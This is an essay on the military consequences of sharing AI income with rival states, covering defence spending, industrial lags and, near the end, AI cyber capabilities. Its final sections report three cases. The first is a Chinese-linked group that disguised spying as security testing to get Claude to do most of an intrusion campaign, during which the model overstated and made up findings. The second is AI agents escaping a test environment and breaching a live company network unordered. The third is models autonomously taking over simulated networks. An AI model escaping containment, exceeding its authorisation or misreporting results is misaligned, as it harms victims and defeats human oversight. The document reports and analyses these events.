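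In *Oil and Conflict* (2013), Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui compared countries that drilled for oil and found it with countries that drilled and found none. Because finding oil is partly luck, this comparison helps separate the effect of oil from the effect of being the kind of country that has it. Cotet and Tsui found little robust evidence that discoveries lead to civil war, but discoveries did raise military spending in nondemocratic countries.

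In *Petro-Aggression* (2013), Jeff Colgan found that oil exporters have been in military disputes with other states more often than non-exporters. He traced this mainly to exporters with revolutionary governments, such as Libya under Gaddafi. Revolutionary leaders are more willing to take risks abroad, and oil income helps them stay in power if those risks turn out badly. Saudi Arabia, which has more oil than Libya but has not had a revolution, has been much more cautious.

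Many oil states still have high military burdens. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), whose estimates most researchers use, puts the burden in 2025 at 8.8 per cent in Algeria, 6.5 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 4.7 per cent in Kuwait, compared with 2.5 per cent worldwide. It gives 5.7 per cent for Oman. Norway, also rich in oil, spent only 1.6 per cent in 2016, but has since raised its burden to 3.3 per cent, as other European states have raised theirs.

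Official budgets can also leave out oil money. Iran's published military spending is 2.1 per cent of GDP, but Iran also pays for missiles and drones with oil revenue that never enters the budget, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*. Russia publishes its total national defence budget, but SIPRI estimates that about 79 per cent of that budget is now classified. A leader could not rely on its rival's published accounts to find out how the rival spent a share of AI income.

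### How threat changes the share

The last column of the table uses SIPRI's figures to give a rough comparison of how much of their new income, from any source, states spent on their militaries. It divides the rise in yearly military spending between 2016 and 2025 by the rise in yearly GDP, after inflation. Only large differences are meaningful, because the calculation uses rounded figures for military spending as a share of GDP.

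| State | Burden in 2016 | Burden in 2025 | Real rise in military spending | Extra military spending per 100 dollars of extra GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% | 62% | 2 |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% | 11% | 2 |
| India | 2.5% | 2.3% | 39% | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.2% | 6.5% | 12% | 2 |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% | 96% | 13 |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% | 207% | 13 |
| Israel | 5.2% | 7.8% | 120% | 13 |
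| Algeria | 5.7% | 8.8% | 89% | 23 |

The differences between these states seem to have more to do with danger than with growth. Russia and Israel have been at war, Poland borders both Russia and Ukraine, and Algeria has a long quarrel with Morocco over Western Sahara. Algeria and Saudi Arabia both export oil, but Algeria's figure is more than ten times as high. The column does not show that growth caused the spending. Poland would surely have armed after Russia invaded Ukraine even if its economy had not grown, and it paid for some of the spending from existing income.

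Differences this large would matter in the earlier bargaining example, where B had a fifth of the AI income and had to convert it at more than 2.67 times A's rate to gain on A. B would gain if it converted 13 per cent, as Poland did, and A converted 2 per cent. A state that sees its rival approaching a decisive lead in AI might well feel as threatened as Poland does.

Older history also suggests that fear drives military spending more than growth does. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001), a study for the US Army, examined France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States as they industrialised between 1870 and 1939. Before 1913, the military's share of output did not rise dramatically in France, Germany or the United States, despite profound changes in their economies. In Japan it more than doubled. The researchers found no consistent statistical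 link between growth and military spending, even after a delay of several years. From the historical record, they judged that fear of other states was a driving factor in 12 of the 15 episodes they examined. Their data were patchy, and telling fear from ambition is partly a matter of opinion, particularly as the two often went together.

Collier and Hoeffler's 2002 paper estimates how several factors affect a state's military burden, holding the others constant. A state fighting an international war has a burden 2.5 percentage points higher. A state that has fought one at any time since 1945 has a burden 1.3 points higher, and Collier and Hoeffler found no evidence that this effect fades. Dictatorships spend about 2 points more than full democracies, partly as patronage. Under military rule, for example, Nigeria's navy gradually acquired more admirals than ships. States also respond to their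 neighbours' spending. If two neighbours each decide to raise their burden by 1 point, each ends up about 2.5 points higher as they react to each other's increases.

Burdens also rise with income per head, by about 0.6 percentage points each time income doubles. If AI doubled the income of a state with a 2 per cent burden, this pattern would raise its military spending to about 5.3 per cent of its old GDP, compared with 4 per cent at a constant burden. But the pattern may exist mainly because governments of rich countries can tax and borrow more easily. A government that can already do both would not necessarily spend a larger share of GDP on arms as its country gets richer, and China's share has not risen over the past decade.

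### China's growth

China's GDP was about 1.3 trillion dollars when it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. SIPRI estimates that China spent 336 billion dollars on its military in 2025, or 1.7 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of nearly 20 trillion dollars. The same share of its 2001 GDP would have been about 23 billion dollars. China therefore did not need to spend a growing share of its income on arms to become the world's second largest military spender.

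Those who think trade financed a rival can point to the narrowing gap between American and Chinese military spending. China's has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest run in SIPRI's records. Calculated from SIPRI's figures, American spending was about 4.1 times China's in 2016 but only 2.8 times in 2025. Some of the latest narrowing came from a cut in American military aid to other countries. China is using the money to modernise all its forces by 2035, and in 2025 it was testing prototypes of two new combat aircraft. This is what one would expect from Gowa's argument about trading with an adversary.

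China's military spending can also be read as restrained. It stayed at about 1.7 per cent of GDP throughout the decade, well below the American share, and about 98 of every 100 dollars of new income went to other things. China could have matched the American military budget in 2025 by spending 4.8 per cent of GDP, only slightly above Poland's share. At Russia's share of 7.5 per cent, it would have spent about 1.5 trillion dollars, more than one and a half times the American budget.

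China did restrain its military spending, but a small share of a fast-growing economy was still enough to change the military balance. The first reading's claim about trade is weaker, because China was already growing quickly before 2001 and nobody knows exactly how much of its later growth depended on foreign markets. If a quarter of today's Chinese economy would not exist without those markets, trade would account for about 84 billion dollars of the military budget.

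A transfer to a country as rich as China might also matter much less than China's own decision to arm. Suppose AI adds 5 trillion dollars a year to the two economies, of which the United States keeps four fifths and China receives one fifth. At their present burdens, the United States would spend another 124 billion dollars a year on its military and China another 17 billion, so the American lead would grow from 2.8 to about 3.1 times. To keep its relative position, China would have to spend about 4.4 per cent of its share on arms. But without any AI income, China could add nearly 200 billion dollars a year to its military budget by raising its burden by one percentage point.

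### Japan and Germany

In 2016, Japan spent 0.9 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces and Germany spent 1.1 per cent, though both could easily have afforded more. They show that a rich state can leave most of its latent power (the wealth, people and technology from which it could build military force) unused for decades. West Germany is a weaker example because, although it gave up nuclear weapons, it spent around 3 per cent of GDP on its forces for much of the Cold War. Germany's military spending fell below 2 per cent of GDP only after 1990.

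Neither country had to rely on itself, because the United States had promised to defend both. That protection now looks less certain, and the dangers have grown. According to SIPRI, Japan's military burden had reached 1.4 per cent by 2025, its highest since 1958, in response to worries about China and North Korea. Germany's had reached 2.3 per cent. Jade Guiberteau Ricard, a SIPRI researcher quoted in StratPost's *SIPRI: Global Military Spending Rises in 2025*, attributes the rise among European NATO members to their pursuit of self-reliance and to American pressure to carry more of the cost.

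Germany's military spending grew by 118 per cent after inflation between 2016 and 2025, almost twice as much as China's. Nearly all of the increase came from spending a larger share of GDP on the military, because the German economy barely grew. The government has exempted military spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the constitutional limit on debt and promised to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on the military by 2029. Germany's long restraint in military spending had depended on conditions that other states could change.

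A leader sharing AI income should therefore be wary of assuming that a rival's military burden will stay low. If the rival spends little because it feels safe, the leader's own progress in AI could end the restraint the deal relies on. Large peacetime increases have at least been slow enough to notice. Germany took nine years to double its burden, and Poland took as long to raise its own by 2.6 percentage points. Only Ukraine's burden rose much faster, from 3.7 to 40 per cent, while it was fighting an invasion.

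### Fast growth at a constant burden

If the burden stays the same, the military budget grows as fast as the economy. The table starts from a budget of 100.

| Yearly growth | Time for the budget to double | Budget after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 134 |
| 5.5% (close to China's over the past decade) | 13 years | 171 |
| 8% | 9 years | 216 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Some economists think AI could eventually bring economic growth of 30 per cent a year, though no large economy has ever sustained anything like it. After ten years of such growth, a state that kept spending 1.7 per cent of its GDP on arms would be spending the equivalent of 23 per cent of its original GDP each year. It would have built up forces on the scale of a war economy without devoting a larger share of its income to arms.

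If its rival grew equally fast at a constant burden, the ratio between their budgets would not change. But small differences in growth would add up. If one economy grew by 30 per cent a year and the other by 25, the first state's budget would rise 48 per cent relative to the second's in ten years. A deal that shares AI income in fixed proportions could let such a gap open or could close one, depending on how much each economy grew from other sources.

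Military budgets might not keep up with growth this fast. Castillo and colleagues found that the best predictor of a state's military spending was what it had spent the year before, which suggests that governments adjust slowly. Suppose the economy grows by 30 per cent a year and the military budget by only 10 per cent. After three years, the budget has grown by a third, but it has fallen from 2 per cent of GDP to 1.2 per cent. The falling share would make the state look more peaceful, yet the government could then raise its military budget by another 65 per cent in a single year and only return to 2 per cent of GDP, if its arms industry could absorb the money.

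## From national wealth to usable military force

A government that raises its military budget by 65 per cent in one year will not have 65 per cent more force by the end of that year. It has to collect the money and sign contracts with firms that can make what it wants, and those firms need machines, materials and workers. The armed forces then need people who can operate the weapons, a doctrine (an agreed way of fighting) that suits the weapons, and commanders who can apply it against an enemy.

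Even the first step, gaining control of the wealth, can fail. In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Fareed Zakaria argues that the United States, already one of the world's largest economies in the 1880s, kept a tiny army and passed up chances to expand abroad because the federal government was too weak to extract much of the nation's wealth. Expansion followed in the 1890s, once the government had grown stronger. Conquerors have also had trouble extracting wealth. Harrison (1998) reports in *The economics of World War II* that Germany took 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the poor farming regions of eastern Europe. Germany had counted on the east to make it self-sufficient, but France supplied as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union.

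A yearly payment of AI income from one government to another would skip this step because it would go straight to the treasury. If a government collects 30 per cent of GDP in taxes, a payment of 100 million dollars adds as much to its revenue as 333 million dollars of economic growth. AI income that reaches a rival's firms and workers is therefore harder to convert into military force than the same sum paid to its finance ministry. The difference is smaller for a state such as China, which can tax and borrow easily.

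Factories also expand more slowly than budgets. If a government spends 65 per cent more with firms that can make only 10 per cent more, either prices rise by half or a third of the money is committed to orders the firms cannot yet fill. Three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germany announced a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces, but spent almost none of it that year. In December it ordered 35 F-35 fighters from the United States. The manufacturer was already building the aircraft in quantity, yet the German air force did not expect the first ones at their home base until 2027.

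Weapons are of little use without people to operate and maintain them. By Harrison's figures, Japan built more than six times as many combat aircraft in 1944 as in 1941, but by then it was short of fuel and experienced pilots. The United States spent nearly 90 billion dollars over two decades on Afghanistan's army and police. Some soldiers existed only on the payroll, and the air force relied on foreign contractors to keep its aircraft flying. When the Americans and the contractors left in 2021, the army collapsed within weeks.

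### Measuring what a state could build

Because so much can go wrong in turning wealth into military force, scholars disagree about how to measure latent power. Klaus Knorr, in *The War Potential of Nations* (1956), named three ingredients: economic capacity, administrative competence and the motivation to fight. Only the first appears in economic statistics. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), uses wealth and population, because a state needs both money and soldiers. He counts actual armies separately and warns that even the balance of armies is not a very reliable guide to who will win, because strategy, intelligence, resolve, weather or disease can decide a war.

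Michael Beckley argues that measures of national power should subtract the cost of supporting the population. Suppose one state has 100 million people with an income of 10,000 dollars each, and another has a billion people with 1,000 dollars each. Both have a GDP of a trillion dollars. If it takes 800 dollars a year to feed, police and look after each person, the first state has 920 billion dollars left over and the second has 200 billion. Nobody has good historical records of these costs, so in *The Power of Nations* (2018) Beckley estimated net power roughly, by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. By that measure, the first state is ten times as powerful as the second.

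Beckley had already found that income per head matters in war. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) summarises his earlier study of why some armies fight better than others. Democracy and Western culture seemed to help, but once he held income per head constant, they no longer explained the differences, and democracy even appeared to weaken states. The American defeat in Vietnam was the most obvious exception. In 2018 he tested the net measure on the disputes and wars of the past two centuries. It matched the winners more often than either GDP or an older index that combines population, soldiers, military spending, steel and energy use.

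One of his cases is the long rivalry between China and Japan. According to Harrison, China's GDP before the Second World War was about 1.4 times that of Japan and its colonies, and its population was 3.1 times as large. Judged by GDP, China should have had the advantage. But its income per head was only about 0.45 of Japan's, so its net power was 1.4 × 0.45, or 0.63 of Japan's. When Japan attacked in 1937, the Chinese economy disintegrated, and Harrison thinks China escaped immediate destruction only because it was too large for Japan to conquer all at once.

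The same calculation gives worse results for two other campaigns of that war.

| First side against second | GDP, first side relative to second | Net power, first side relative to second | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China against Japan, 1937 | 1.4 | 0.6 | Japan took the main cities of the coast |
| Britain and France against Germany, 1940 | 1.3 | 1.4 | France fell in six weeks |
| Soviet Union against Germany, 1941 | 1.0 | 0.4 | The Soviet Union won, with Allied help |

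(The ratios use Harrison's figures for 1938, without Austria or the British and French colonies.)

Three campaigns are too few to overturn a test on two centuries of conflict, but the two failures are informative. France and Britain had the resources, but Germany used its own better. The Soviet Union was poor, but Harrison describes a system of coercion, planning and food procurement that let it mobilise like a much richer country. These advantages are Knorr's second and third ingredients, which neither GDP nor Beckley's measure captures directly.

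Beckley's measure of net power rises with the square of GDP when population is fixed, so a transfer that adds 10 per cent to a state's income adds 21 per cent to its net power. This probably exaggerates the danger of sharing AI income. Income per head predicts military success partly because rich countries usually have skilled workers, good engineers and competent officials, and a state does not acquire these simply by receiving money from a foreign government. Oil had made Kuwait far richer per head than Iraq by 1990, but Iraq overran it in two days. The measure is a better guide to the power a country gains when it earns the income by learning to use AI throughout its own economy.

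### How quickly economies have turned to war

The table gives Harrison's figures for military spending as a percentage of national income during the Second World War. They show how much a state can spend on its military when it believes its survival is at stake.

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Largest rise in two years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 | 31 |
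| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 38 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 | 44 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – | 29 |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 | 43 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – | 15 |

(The Soviet figures are at constant prices and the others at current prices.)

Poland's recent rise of 2.6 points in nine years was slow compared with these. But the table also shows that fear alone was not enough to mobilise an economy. Italy's military spending stalled at less than a quarter of its income even as the war came closer, and Japan's rose sharply only when it was already losing. Both countries depended on imported fuel and materials, which the Allied blockade cut off. Britain also depended on imports, and had a smaller GDP and territory than Germany, but it had the ships, transport and administration to bring in food and ration it.

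Poor countries' economies have usually broken down under the strain of mobilizing for war. As factories switched to making weapons, they made fewer goods for farmers to buy, so farmers sold less food to the towns. Harrison notes that in the First World War the economies of Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany failed in that order, the poorest first.

The Soviet economy also had outside help. The United States supplied Britain and the Soviet Union with products of its more advanced industry, while Soviet forces did much of the fighting. The United States intended these goods to strengthen the recipients' militaries, and this worked well because the goods filled gaps that the recipients could not quickly fill themselves. A leader who wants a transfer to stay peaceful would have to know where such gaps are and avoid filling them.

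Spending rose faster than output. The United States built about 1,400 combat aircraft in December 1941, the month it entered the war, and averaged 2,100 a month in 1942, 4,500 in 1943 and 6,200 in 1944 (calculated from Harrison's figures). The car maker Ford began building a bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. It completed its first bomber in the autumn of 1942 and did not reach its goal of one an hour until 1944. Ford was among the best mass producers in the world, but a bomber had far more parts than a car, and the designers kept changing them.

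The armed forces took as long to build up as the factories did. American forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to 11.4 million in 1944. According to Harrison, Britain and the United States spent 1942 and 1943 building an advantage of about three to one before they invaded France. They could wait because their allies and the oceans kept the enemy away. Germany and Japan had armed earlier and hoped to win before the richer side was ready, and by Harrison's account they nearly did.

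### Shells and drones since 2022

European governments have had a milder version of the same experience since 2022. In early 2023, an Estonian estimate put European output of 155-millimetre artillery shells at 20,000 to 25,000 a month, or at most 300,000 a year. That March, the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months. It delivered about half of them on time and the rest by late 2024. In January 2024, the European Commission put capacity, which can exceed actual output, at a million a year and aimed for two million by the end of 2025. Journalists from several European newsrooms who investigated the claims in 2024 thought the real figure was much lower. American output rose from about 14,000 shells a month before the invasion to about 40,000 in 2025, against a goal of 100,000.

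Europe could easily have afforded more shells. At 5,000 euros each, two million shells cost 10 billion euros, or less than a tenth of one per cent of the European Union's GDP. The main shortages were of explosives and propellant, which few European plants still made. Firms also hesitated to build new plants before governments signed long contracts, because orders had dried up after the Cold War. A richer Europe would not have had shells much sooner unless it had spent some of the extra money before the war.

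Ukraine expanded its drone production far more quickly. It made only a few thousand in 2022. In December 2023, President Zelensky promised a million small attack drones for the following year, and Ukrainian officials later reported that the country had made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. These figures come from a wartime government, and outsiders cannot check them. Most of the drones are also small and fly a single mission. But even if the true numbers are half as large, production grew several hundredfold in two years.

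A small attack drone costs perhaps 500 dollars. Workshops can assemble one from motors, cameras and batteries that firms already make for hobbyists. Ukraine could therefore use an existing civilian supply chain instead of building a whole one itself. Much of this equipment comes from China, however, so Ukraine remains exposed to Chinese export limits.

### Why advanced weapons take longer

Some scholars think that technology has made it harder over the past century to convert wealth into military force. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) compares Imperial Germany's copying of British battleships with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built ships in 1905,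 but in 1912 and 1913 it commissioned two battleships that were larger and faster than their British counterparts. The Chinese case covers 1991 to 2018, and Gilli and Gilli judge that China still had not caught up by the end.

They attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Three hundred components form about 45,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 300,000 form about 45 billion. In most pairs, the components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software has grown as well, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

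A stolen design is now of little use without an advanced industrial base and tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

In an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli illustrated such knowledge by listing mistakes that can destroy a modern weapon, including impurities in a turbine blade, slightly wrong cooling holes in an engine, and rinsing a new weld with water that contains too much chloroform. He said that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than 20 billion dollars on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. He said that some production skills take a very long time to learn, however much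 a country wants them, in response to political scientists' usual objection that a determined state will find a way.

Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, was not fully persuaded. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he pointed out that governments use export controls and anti-proliferation treaties to stop weapons technology from spreading. Treaties would be unnecessary if complexity were enough of a barrier. He also thought Gilli and Gilli had neglected the arms trade, through which a state can buy what it cannot copy. Their reply, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), stressed that the margin for error is small, and that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

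China's record since then partly supports both sides. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but agrees that advanced technologies are hard to copy. NDU Press (2020) observes that China made remarkable gains with less than half the American military budget, and that absorbing or stealing technology was only part of the reason. By 2025 China was testing two new combat aircraft of its own. So the barrier Gilli and Gilli describe seems to have delayed China for decades without stopping it. A share of AI income would have paid for more engine tests in those decades, but China apparently lacked engineering skill more than money. Whether AI could supply that skill is a separate question.

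Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. A rich state can lack the second. An aircraft carrier, for instance, needs thousands of people who have practised launching and recovering aircraft at sea, and a navy that promotes officers who understand carriers. Organisational capacity is hard to measure, though. Horowitz used age as the measure for terrorist groups, reasoning that older groups are more rigid, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF replied that size would be a better guide.

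In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power mainly by spreading through many industries over decades. The country that invents them may gain less than the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to use them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but on Ding's account the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its manufacturing. If AI follows this pattern, a rival that receives model weights or research results will gain strength from them only as fast as its firms and armed forces learn to use them.

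Pruet and colleagues also compare AI with electricity, which factories first used simply to replace their central source of mechanical power. They interviewed senior figures in national security, many of whom thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends more on assimilation than on the technology. He said a feast is no help if "your jaw is wired shut". A leader can take some reassurance about sharing from this, because a rival may be slow to assimilate AI, but slow assimilation would also hold back the leader's own forces. A rival whose forces adapt faster could gain on the leader even with a smaller share and poorer systems.

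### What cheap drones change

In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli also applied the argument about complexity to drones. He said that the debate on drone warfare had almost faded away because drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures, were harder to develop than most people acknowledged, and needed communications that most countries lacked. Three years later, Ukraine and Russia began using drones on a scale that few had imagined. Gilli's doubts applied better to large military drones than to $500 ones, because an army expects to lose the cheap drones and can send twice as many if jamming brings down half of them.

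Organisation still mattered. Ukraine trained pilots in large numbers, set up a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and let front-line units deal directly with the workshops that built their drones. When Russian jamming improved, makers on both sides turned to drones that trail a thin optical fibre and need no radio link. Ukraine had unusual reasons to change fast, and other armies may need longer to learn the same methods in peacetime. But the Ukrainian case suggests that an army can meet Horowitz's second requirement within months when the technology is simple and the need is obvious.

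Cheap weapons therefore weaken the argument that extra income is slow to become military force. In the earlier example, China received a trillion dollars of AI income and spent 17 billion of it on its military, the same share of income as it spends now. That would buy 34 million drones a year at 500 dollars each, several times the number Ukraine planned for 2025. But these drones are most useful to an army that is already close to its enemy, and most could not fly far enough to matter in a war over Taiwan, which is at least 130 kilometres from the mainland.

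Missiles have a longer range than small drones and can still be much cheaper than their targets. In the interview, Gady put the price of a long-range anti-ship missile at between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, compared with more than 13 billion for the newest American aircraft carrier. Gilli accepted that weapons designed to defeat an expensive system often cost much less than the system, but noted that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, which suggested that it did not think missiles were enough. Gilli and Gilli hold that countermeasures can only cancel an enemy's advantage, while a state that wants to control the air or send forces overseas still needs complex platforms. On this view, a rival could quickly turn a share of AI income into the ability to keep others out, but conquering distant territory would usually require the slower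 process of developing those platforms.

### How long the lag has been

Converting wealth into weapons that industry can mass-produce has taken roughly one to three years. Ukraine's drones took closer to one year, and bombers and artillery shells closer to three. For the most complex weapons, a state that buys from an existing production line abroad may wait four or five years, and one that has to develop its own may need twenty or more. Training and reorganisation partly overlap with production, but they can still add years.

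These lags depended on the industry each state already had. Europe would have expanded shell production faster if it had kept its explosives plants, and Ukraine could hardly have made millions of drones without the factories that supply hobbyists. A rival could therefore spend its whole share of AI income on civilian factories, engineering schools and spare electricity supply, keep its military burden unchanged, and still shorten the time needed to arm. China already makes most of the world's civilian drones. A leading state that watched only military budgets would miss this preparation, and the warning time it was counting on could shrink without the rival breaking any promise.

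## AI services turned to cyber operations and intelligence

A government that already uses a general AI model may only need to give it new instructions to use it for military or intelligence work. Within hours, the model could be looking for weaknesses in a rival's network, translating intercepted messages or helping to plan a military operation. By contrast, Ukraine's drone workshops needed motors and Europe's shell makers needed explosives before they could turn money into weapons.

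OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI first gave a model this rating in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. Astra is a general model that customers also use for programming and research, though the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

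### What the recipient still needs

An attacker needs a way into the target's network, which may have no connection to the internet. Analysts need secret data. A model can translate a thousand intercepted calls in minutes, but only if a state has intercepted them first. Experienced officers have to decide which targets matter and notice when the model is wrong. They also need servers that the victim cannot easily trace or block. Political leaders have to accept the risk that the victim finds out and retaliates. AI does little to reduce that risk and may increase it, because a model working quickly can do damage that nobody ordered.

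The United States and China already have the agencies, data and decades of experience to use AI services for cyber operations and intelligence. A small country with no foreign intelligence service would get much less military value from the same services. Erik Gartzke made a related argument about cyberattacks in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), which predates current AI. He argued that they mostly do temporary damage, so they mainly help states that can follow up with conventional force, and tend to widen existing differences in power. If he is right, AI services are fairly safe to share with weak states and riskier to share with the rival whose restraint the leader most wants.

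### What the British tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI models get in attacking them without human help. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

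A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Zero Energy has stronger protections, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had solved it in every completed run.

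| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
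| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

(A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.)

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of about 15 hours and 168 dollars for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 43 hours and 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. Each gift in the earlier choice between a food subsidy and AI labour was worth 100 million dollars, enough for nearly 600,000 runs at the lower price. A shortage of targets and trained staff would limit a state with that budget long before a shortage of money did.

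AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. It sets a fixed limit on how much text the model may process. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

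If the length of tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, a state with a two-year contract for the best available model would end up with one that could handle tasks 34 times as long as the first could. The leader would then be supplying a more capable model than the one whose risks it had weighed. But the estimate is shaky for the most capable models, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that tests models on broader software tasks, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

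The simulations are easier to attack than real networks. The Last Ones has no defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff to respond. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the protections built into Windows, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without passwords. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on such attacks, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive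 Capabilities*.

Tests on real software and hardware show a similar advance but a clearer limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-evaluation firm Irregular, reports that the success rate rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class.

A spy may also have to stay hidden for months, and a general needs an attack to work on a chosen day, but taking over a simulated network doesn't test either ability. Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so an attacker who gains in one usually loses in another. AI clearly adds speed, but if it doesn't also add control, commanders may hesitate to rely on it in a war.

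### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers disguised the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

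Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic admitted that the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret, so people had to check its output. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published almost none of the technical evidence needed to verify its account. Some doubted that the attackers could have got so much more out of the model than ordinary users do, and others noted that the group relied mostly on widely available tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the campaign as almost entirely the work of AI, but people chose the targets. Booz Allen and Anthropic both sell products for cyber defence, so neither is disinterested.

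If Anthropic's account is broadly right, a foreign state used a commercial service as an intelligence tool without needing any transfer. Anthropic noticed because it ran the model on its own computers. It then took about ten days to trace the operation while closing accounts and warning victims, which is a long time if an attacker needs only hours.

Booz Allen lists two later cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and, without orders from any attacker, broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in another Asian country.

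Most AI-assisted attacks so far seem less sophisticated than the tests. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in them since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, but they exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. In November, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That month an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said it appeared to involve AI, although investigators had not finished.

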